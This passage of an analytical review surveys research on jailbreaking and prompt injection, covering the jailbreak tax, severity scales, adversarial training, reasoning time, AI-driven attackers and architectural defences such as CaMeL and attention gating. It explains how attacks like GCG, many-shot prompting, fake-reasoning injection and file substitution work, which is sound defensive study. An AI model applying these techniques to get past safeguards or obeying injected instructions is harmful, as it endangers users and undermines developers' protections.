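The dollar figures are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out labour and the cost of replacing closed accounts. They are most useful as a comparison of how well four models resist the same fixed attacks. They also cover only the cost of attack. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards but have no figures for what that work cost, so the leaderboard can't show whether the defenders got good value.

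### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak is worth little if the answers are wrong, and the leaderboard doesn't test whether they are correct. Its graders compared each answer with a checklist of harmful details, which the team had extracted from answers by a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. A match shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the details are correct or that the attacker learned anything the open-weight model wouldn't have provided.

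Some jailbreaks make a model worse at its task, perhaps because it has to decode a cipher or keep up an elaborate role-play while it works. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues measured it in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which Zhu and colleagues summarise. They tried eight attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions in mathematics and biology. The tax was close to zero for some attacks, including one that filled the prompt with many examples, but over 90 per cent for some that used another language model to rewrite the request.

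That was encouraging for defenders, because it suggested that attackers might get past the safeguards only to receive bad answers. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still held for stronger models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers. They applied these to harmless multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences, so that they could score the answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They calculated the tax as

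tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

Averaged over the jailbreaks and five sets of questions, the tax was 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Accuracy on three of the sets fell as follows:

| Model | Graduate-level science | Biology knowledge | DNA cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
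| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% |
| Opus 4.6, highest effort | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Stronger models lose less accuracy mainly because they are better at reading ciphers; Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode the question. Accuracy also tended to fall more with jailbreaks that added more text and on questions that needed more reasoning. Opus 4.6 still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the cloning problems. But the quality of the answers matters more to an attacker than the percentage lost, and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

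The two papers used different attacks, so the gap between their figures doesn't by itself show that the jailbreak tax has fallen. Better evidence comes from comparing models within Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the stronger models lost no more performance than the weaker ones under nearly every jailbreak. However, they tested only Claude models and assume that the results carry over from harmless questions to harmful ones.

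Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an average over all of them includes many attacks that no longer work. One cipher got through on 52 to 92 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, but reduced the model's performance by about a third. A fake government exercise got through on 84 per cent of prompts for two of the three guarded models and reduced performance by 10 to 14 per cent. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through almost every time with almost no loss of performance, averaging 2 per cent for Opus 4.6 at its highest effort. Good classifiers may therefore still leave less capable attackers with worse answers, while the most capable attackers lose almost no performance.

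A small jailbreak tax on each answer can compound over a long project. Suppose a plan needs eight correct answers in a row, each as hard as the graduate-level science questions. A 5.5 per cent tax, which lowers accuracy from 92.4 to 87.3 per cent, cuts the chance of getting all eight right from 53 to 34 per cent, a loss of more than a third. An attacker who can check the answers and retry would lose less.

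Zhu and colleagues did find a larger jailbreak tax when the model worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and helper agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced the scores of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40 per cent on average. They call this result preliminary. The agents often stopped using the cipher they were supposed to use, and a skilled attacker might have adapted the jailbreaks better. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right for question answering, but there is too little evidence to say how large the tax on agents would be with a skilled attacker.

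### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that takes account of both cost and payoff. It has four parts:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
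- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 (none) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to find and use.

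Adding the scores is simple but somewhat crude. A technique that adds little capability but that anyone can find and use might get the same total as one that adds a lot but that only a specialist could find. The two need different responses because the first is probably already in use, while the second may leave the developer time for a fix. The power to raise a level helps only if reviewers notice the problem.

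Who scores a jailbreak also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes developers who listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so he has a stake in the dispute, as do the developers.

A common scale could narrow such disagreements. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the export controls on Fable 5, when companies and governments had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks needed an urgent response. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software vulnerabilities.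 The Forum's system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four parts of Anthropic's draft.

Any such rating can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably score at or near zero too, because much weaker models could reproduce its results. As freely available models improve, more jailbreaks will score lower even if no developer fixes them.

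## Model size, adversarial training and reasoning time

The first premise of the argument for attacker advantage is that there are too many possible prompts for a defender to cover. This would matter much less if a model that learned to resist some attacks also resisted unfamiliar ones. A developer might achieve this by using more computation on the model itself: making it larger, training it on attacks or letting it reason for longer before it answers.

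### Size alone

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) was the first large public study of how size and training affect a language model's resistance to attack. It covered two families of open-weight models, Pythia with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

Most of the models worked as classifiers rather than chatbots. In six tasks, they had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two AI conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. An attack succeeded if it made the model misjudge an example it had previously got right. Attack success is easy to score on these tasks, and even tiny models do well on most of them, so models that differ in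 size more than a thousandfold can be compared. A seventh task used the chat versions of Qwen2.5 and measured how often an attack got the model to answer a harmful request it had previously refused.

All three attacks insert a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the prompt. RandomToken and BEAST need only black-box access. RandomToken tries random strings until one works or it reaches a set limit, while BEAST builds a string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. GCG is stronger but needs white-box access, because it uses the model's gradients (calculations of how a small change to the input would affect the output) to choose which tokens to swap.

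Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth the size, and on word length, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed. The chat models became steadily more robust with size, but they had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones learned more from it.

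### Training on attacks

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the original data. They strengthened the attack each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved.

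Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate down to 10 per cent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Compute for pretraining, the initial training on general text, grows in proportion to N for these models, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3 per cent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

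The true exponent may be higher, because the small models' figures may be inflated. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for only five. For the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, Canale estimated an exponent of 0.25, but the margin of error ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

For the first premise, it matters more whether training on one attack also protects against others. Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training on a weak attack did much less against a strong one. In Canale's analysis, GCG's success rate never fell below 15 per cent against models trained only on RandomToken.

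Adversarial training also gave less protection when the attacker's string was moved. When GCG put it 90 per cent of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of the protection they had gained, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training didn't reliably protect any model. Howe and colleagues ran this prefix test only once for each model because it required so much computation, so the exact figures are uncertain. These tests changed only the string's position, and someone jailbreaking a chatbot can change far more. Adversarial training seems to protect models against attacks fairly similar to those in the training data, with larger models protected against a somewhat wider range.

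### Attack compute against defence compute

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' spending directly. For each model size, they plotted the compute that GCG needs for a 2 per cent success rate, per example attacked, against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along an axis multiplies the compute by the same amount. A straight line on such a plot has the equation

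C = kD^s

where D is defence compute, C is attack compute, s is the slope and k sets the height of the line. Doubling D multiplies C by 2^s. A slope of 1 on this plot therefore means that the attacker's cost doubles when the defender's does, which is the break-even value of 2 in the earlier definition, C(2D)/C(D).

Every line on the plot had a slope below 1. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled its compute would only double the compute the attacker needed. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

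However, the lines for larger models were higher, so the same defence compute gave more protection. A developer who moves to a larger model and also does more adversarial training could do better than any single line suggests. Suppose the compute needed for an attack is C = √D for a small model and C = 3√D for a larger one, where D is defence compute. At D = 100, attacking the small model takes 10 units of compute. Raising D to 400 would increase that to 20, but also switching to the larger model would increase it to 60, a sixfold rise for a fourfold increase in defence compute.

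Howe and colleagues conclude that defence could eventually gain the advantage if the lines keep moving this way as models grow. Canale's estimate allows a rough check. Each step of a GCG attack requires running the model, so an attack with a fixed number of steps needs compute proportional to N. The defence compute needed to hold the attack's success rate at 10 per cent grows only as N^0.60. As models grow, attack compute therefore rises as D^(1/0.60), or about D^1.67, well above break-even.

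The attack takes 128 steps whatever the size of the model, and needs more compute against a larger model only because each step takes more compute to run. Legitimate requests need more compute for the same reason. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern in chat models from the Qwen2.5 family. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, took 20 times as much compute to breach with GCG as the smallest, with 0.5 billion, and 2.8 times as much with an attack called JailBroken, but success rates were similar across sizes. The larger model does about 14 times as much computation per token, which could account for most of the twentyfold increase.

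There are other reasons to be cautious about the extrapolation. A larger model is more capable, so attackers have more to gain from breaking it. The slopes come from classifiers with two possible outputs, whereas a chatbot can give harmful help in many ways. Most jailbreaks that people write for chatbots also rely on stories, role-play or ciphers rather than strings of odd tokens. The results apply more directly to the classifiers that developers use as filters. Defenders might also do better than the plot suggests, because GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples and other methods need less.

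### Adversarial training at OpenAI

OpenAI has since used adversarial training on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that took about as much compute to train as the final, reward-based training stage of one of the company's recent GPT-5 models.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time. In each round, GPT-Red drafted an attack, tried it on a defender, revised it and submitted a final version. It earned a reward if that version worked, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. As the defenders learned to resist familiar tricks, GPT-Red had to find new ones. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses.

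OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. One family of attacks disguises the attacker's instructions as the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which was not trained against strong automated attackers, resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.

To test whether the protection extended to unfamiliar attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software, from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89 per cent in the best case. The training did more than teach the model to recognise particular prompts, but the protection was still far from complete.

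These results are for prompt injection, and GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. Prompt injection is probably the easier problem for this method, because a model can follow the fairly simple rule of ignoring instructions in third-party material. There is no such rule for a chemistry question that might come from a student or a poisoner. The tests may also overstate GPT-5.6's robustness, since the strongest automated attacker was the same model that had produced its training attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, but they had been attacking older models and had no chance to adapt to this one.

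### Longer reasoning

Adversarial training requires examples of attacks, which developers may not have in advance. Longer reasoning might help without such examples. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, without training them on the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but at any fixed level of effort the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same was true in most tests with hostile instructions on web pages.

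On requests for harmful help, by contrast, an automated attacker that could make up to 25 attempts usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned. It often removed any sign of bad intent from the request, leaving a question that the model's policy might allow it to answer. For this reason, Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between the policy and the grader rather than a lack of robustness. That is a fair defence of the model, but the attacker gets useful information either way.

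Longer reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, and against people. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced:

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

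Going from the least reasoning to the most doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed, but 23 attempts is still not much of an obstacle. The extra reasoning could also be expensive. If the highest level used ten times as much compute as the lowest, the developer would pay ten times as much to serve honest users. An attacker who pays by the token would also face a higher bill.

Attackers may also be able to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview was much less susceptible. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

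Reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unusual case, but only if the model has already learned the rule. Deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model written safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The method cannot remove the ambiguity from questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses.

Results for open-weight models show a similar split. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning allowance of 12 models between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of injected instructions with the smallest allowance and 75 per cent with the largest. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent of them at every allowance.

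If the attacker can read the reasoning, longer reasoning is riskier because it may contain the harmful information. If each token independently has a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)^L. When p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000.

Whether a model refuses may already be determined when its visible reasoning starts. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the internal values of four open-weight models at the first token of their reasoning. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe correctly identified which was which 84 to 95 per cent of the time. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 per cent of prompts. With reasoning on, none of the four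 models both refused more harmful requests and answered more harmless ones. Three became more likely to answer in general, and one became less likely.

If the decision comes early, early intervention should work best. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested this on models that accept both images and text. Steering the first few reasoning steps towards safety cut attack success by 57.6 per cent on one model and 44.6 per cent on another. Shortening or removing the reasoning had little effect.

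Reasoning may work mainly by making better use of what a model has already learned. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, attacked models through images and told them to ignore any text in the picture. The instruction made the attack much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training, but didn't help a model with none. If this also holds for text jailbreaks, longer reasoning will supplement adversarial training but won't replace it.

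### Attackers with better models

Attackers can also use language models, and those models are improving. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so that they would agree to attack. These attackers used four published methods that imitate human jailbreakers, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets.

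The success rate depended mostly on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues convert each model's score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and subtract the target's figure from the attacker's to get the gap δ. For a typical target, they estimate

attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ))

Against a target that scores 80 per cent, an attacker that scores 60 per cent would succeed on about 8 per cent of requests. An attacker as capable as the target would succeed on 31 per cent, and one that scores 90 per cent would succeed on 65 per cent. If both sides' scores rise by the same amount in log-odds, the success rate doesn't change. General progress in AI would then favour neither side, but a model that stays in service while attackers adopt newer ones would become steadily easier to jailbreak.

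The formula also predicts that people who attack models without AI help will become less effective as models improve. That may well be right, but few serious attackers will choose to work without AI help.

Robustness depends on much more than capability. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, though later Llama models returned to the trend. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness (R² = 0.097), so one accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other. A specialised attacker can also be stronger than its test scores indicate. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that were trained to jailbreak much larger models.

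The same survey covers *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), in which Hagendorff and colleagues had four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, try to jailbreak other models through conversation. The overall success rate was 97.14 per cent. The rate may have varied widely between targets, but the result shows that attackers can automate the persuasion that once took a skilled person.

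AI can also develop new attack methods. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a coding agent that writes and improves attack programs. For $116 in API charges, the agent beat the strongest existing method by 17 percentage points on standard targets. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) produced white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, although without any fundamentally new idea. Defenders can no longer assume that an adaptive attack will take an expert weeks of work.

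Developers can use the same techniques before release, and may use them better. In a test on scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. Few outsiders could afford to train such a model. During training, GPT-Red also sometimes had access to a defender's full response and token probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. These advantages could give OpenAI the benefit that Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted when both sides search with similar tools. The benefit is smaller against attackers who search differently, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed.

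## How the network handles instructions, long inputs and images

A model can ignore instructions in third-party material only if it can identify that material. The transformer, the standard design for language models, gives it no reliable way to do so.

### One stream of tokens

A transformer receives the system prompt, the user's message and the contents of any web pages or files as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens called role tags mark where each part begins. Components called attention heads calculate how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. Nothing in that calculation gives a system prompt more authority than a web page. The role tags are themselves tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean from training. Other computer systems can enforce a separation between instructions and data. For example, a processor can block anything stored in memory reserved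 for data from running, whatever the data contains.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well models learn the tags in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained probes to identify the tag from the model's internal values, wrapping the same passages of web text in different tags so that the probes couldn't rely on content. The researchers then took messages people had written to chatbots and tagged them as tool output, the label for material such as a web page. In four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user. The models seem to identify a speaker mostly by style, which an attacker controls, and much less by the tag, which the developer controls.

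Ye and colleagues also tested an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning and needs only black-box access and one message. It worked on about 60 per cent of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that resisted nearly all standard jailbreaks. Rewording the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

Training on GPT-Red's attacks later made GPT-5.6 much more resistant to this trick. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks. GPT-5.6 seems to have learned more than that, but only probes on the model itself would show whether it now tracks where text came from.

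### Training models to rank instructions

An instruction hierarchy settles whose instructions win when they conflict. OpenAI ranks the system message first, then the developer, the user and finally tool output. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule exactly. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top. Then

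Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it doesn't.

A lower-ranked instruction counts only if the model can obey it without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the operator of a maths tutor allows only hints, the model may grant a pupil's request for a hint in French but not a request for the answer.

The definition is exact, but a model only learns to approximate it. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, while an attacking model wrote lower-ranked messages to make it break them. A short program checked each response, so the model couldn't earn rewards by fooling a judge. They then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a shared bounty of about $510 on most targets:

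| Model | Success rate | Average attempts per task | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 91 |
| After hierarchy training | 11.7% | 52 | 448 |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 607 |

The last column divides attempts by the success rate, the measure Miah and colleagues used for the effort behind each success. After training, each success took about five times as many attempts. The model's conversation got slightly worse, with its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71 to 66 per cent, but its science and maths scores held steady. Hierarchy training makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they will fail. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

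### Marking untrusted text

A developer can also mark untrusted text in a way that attackers can't forge. *StruQ* (2024) reserves special delimiters, and a filter strips them from any text that comes from outside. The filter is ordinary software, so a developer can guarantee that an attacker never inserts a real delimiter. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to ignore instructions between the delimiters, but this behaviour is learned, so it doesn't have the same guarantee. SecAlign, a later method, also uses delimiters but trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injected command. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a version for agents, adds no computation when the model runs.

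Both defences stopped nearly all handwritten attacks. GCG, the white-box attack that Howe and colleagues used, beat StruQ about 60 per cent of the time but almost never beat SecAlign. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) designed a white-box attack that searches for tokens that draw the model's attention towards the injected command. It beat SecAlign in 75 per cent of tests on a Mistral model and 57 per cent on a Llama 3 model. The attack added up to 25 tokens, whereas SecAlign's own tests had allowed 20, but an attacker who can plant a whole web page can easily add five more.

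Other defences have done no better against attackers who adapt to them. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defences more than half the time. Nasr and colleagues later had similar success against twelve.

ASIDE puts the mark inside the network by changing the embeddings of data tokens. An embedding is the long list of numbers that represents a token. ASIDE takes these numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), a 90-degree rotation. The same word therefore has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes can change the mark, but the model still has to learn what the mark means.

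Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, trained open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, using ordinary examples and no attacks. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one set of tests and from 45 to 36 per cent on another, with little loss of usefulness. When the researchers removed the rotation from the injected text alone, the model followed that text almost twice as often, so the rotation itself provided some of the protection. However, the tests used only fixed attacks in single exchanges. ASIDE may also not suit agents, because when Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, the model almost entirely lost the ability to use tools.

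Shilov and colleagues propose a different mark, which acts on attention. Each attention head gives every earlier token j a score sⱼ and turns the scores into shares of its attention. Heads of Security multiplies each token's weight by a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the token is trusted:

share of token j = gⱼe^(sⱼ) ÷ Σₖ gₖe^(sₖ)

If a head gives equal scores to one trusted and one untrusted token, each gets half of the head's attention without gates. With gates of 1 and 0.1, the trusted token gets 91 per cent. Each head learns its own gates, so heads involved in following instructions can ignore a web page while other heads attend to it.

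The researchers tested the gates with RL-Hammer, a black-box method that trains a small model to write injections against a particular target. The table gives the highest success rate that any of their attackers reached:

| Defence | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% |
| Heads of Security | 10% | 1% |

The same method reached 36 per cent against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model. The low rates are impressive for a defence that trains only about 18,000 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, but they may partly reflect weak attackers. The attacker that trained against the gated version of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. An attacker that had trained against SecAlign did better. The gates gave useful protection against a white-box method tailored to them but fell far short of stopping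 it. To succeed half the time, that method needed about three times as much compute as it did against the undefended model.

Heads of Security kept most of the models' usefulness, though Llama's score on one set of agent tasks fell from 34 to 18 per cent. SecAlign reduced Llama's accuracy from 56 to 16 per cent on a test of knowledge and reasoning with five worked examples in each prompt, because the model often answered one of the examples instead of the question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that more varied training data would help.

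### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to ignore malicious instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in the plumber's latest email. A planning model, which sees only that request, writes a short program to find the email, extract the amount and account number, and send the payment. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the email and fills in the values. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every action against a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this design leaves the underlying model unmodified.

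An email that tells the assistant to forward the user's passwords now has no effect, however it is worded, because the planner never reads it and the program contains no step that forwards passwords. The email can still supply a false account number. Stopping that requires a policy, such as a rule against paying any account whose number came from an untrusted source, but that rule would also block payment of the plumber's real bill.

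Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the trade-off on 16 banking tasks, each with nine possible injections. They ran CaMeL and their own agent, Randori, which lets the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, the results were:

| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
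| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, policies on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

Separating the two models provided most of the protection, while the policies caused most of the drop in task completion. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of about 20 to 27 percentage points. The injections were a standard set not tuned against CaMeL, and about two-thirds of the pairings of task and injection were easy to stop because the injection needed a tool that the user's task would never call for.

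A guarantee like this also depends on correct code. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserted it into a longer text. They wrote their own system in a language that lets a computer check the security proofs.

The design is harder to apply when the planner can't predict what the agent will encounter. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for anything that might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on simpler tasks, and the agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers can't add steps to the plan, but they can display a fake cookie notice to make the agent follow the branch written for a real one.

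### When the user is the attacker

All these methods of separation protect the user from third parties, so they do little against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. CaMeL's planner would treat a request for ransomware as a legitimate task from its one trusted source, and only its refusal training would stop it from writing the plan. The same limit follows from the formula for Heads of Security. If every token has the same label, every gate has the same value, so the gates cancel out and the network behaves exactly as it did before.

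Hierarchy training is a partial exception because it can teach the model to rank the developer's safety policy above the user's request. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system prompt, 6.6 per cent of the original GPT-5-Mini's responses were unsafe, compared with 0.7 per cent of the trained version's. The model still has to recognise that a request breaks the policy, and a disguised question about chemistry may not appear to.

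ASIDE can help when an application treats everything the user types as data. A translation service could work this way, but a general chatbot has to take instructions from its users. In a test where users tried to extract a password, ASIDE cut their success rate by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

Instructions and data are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose a user pastes in a letter from a landlord and asks an assistant to do what it says. The assistant can't do the job if it treats the letter as data, but treating it as instructions gives whoever wrote the letter the user's authority. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user had similarly asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Forbidding the planner to approve untrusted data blocks the attack, but it also makes the task impossible when the file is genuine.

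With the policies off, CaMeL's planner responded to a similar request by writing a program that would carry out whatever steps the file listed. That gave the file's author the control that the design is meant to withhold. A user who had written the letter as a jailbreak would already control both the instruction and the data, so labelling the letter correctly would not show whether the request was harmful.

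### Long inputs

A longer context window gives an attacker more room. In many-shot jailbreaking, which needs only black-box access, the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern. Anil and colleagues found that its effectiveness follows a power law, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced this on the small Llama 3.1 8B. If p is the probability of a particular harmful reply and n is the number of examples, the simplest form of the law is

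−ln p = Cn^(−α)

where C and α depend on the model and the task. To take invented figures, if C is 8 and α is 0.5, the probability is 0.03 per cent with one example, 14 per cent with 16 and 37 per cent with 64.

Safety training that doubled C would raise the number of examples needed for a 37 per cent chance from 64 to 256. At 100 tokens each, those would fill only a fifth of a 128,000-token window. Halving α instead would raise the number to 4,096, which wouldn't fit. A defence that changes only C therefore delays the attack until windows grow, while one that lowers α can make it infeasible.

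Developers can also counter the pattern directly by adding one example of a refusal to the end of the prompt, as in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). This defence adds the same amount of text however many examples the attacker uses. However, the attack prompts used on commercial models averaged about 2,000 to 5,300 tokens, less than 4 per cent of those models' context windows, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who fills the window.

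Long inputs may weaken safeguards even when they contain no harmful examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), which tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, describes cases where harmless questions or meaningless filler exposed a weakness that harmful examples did not. Length is also a problem for system prompts. Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt, and that adding more system tags didn't help.

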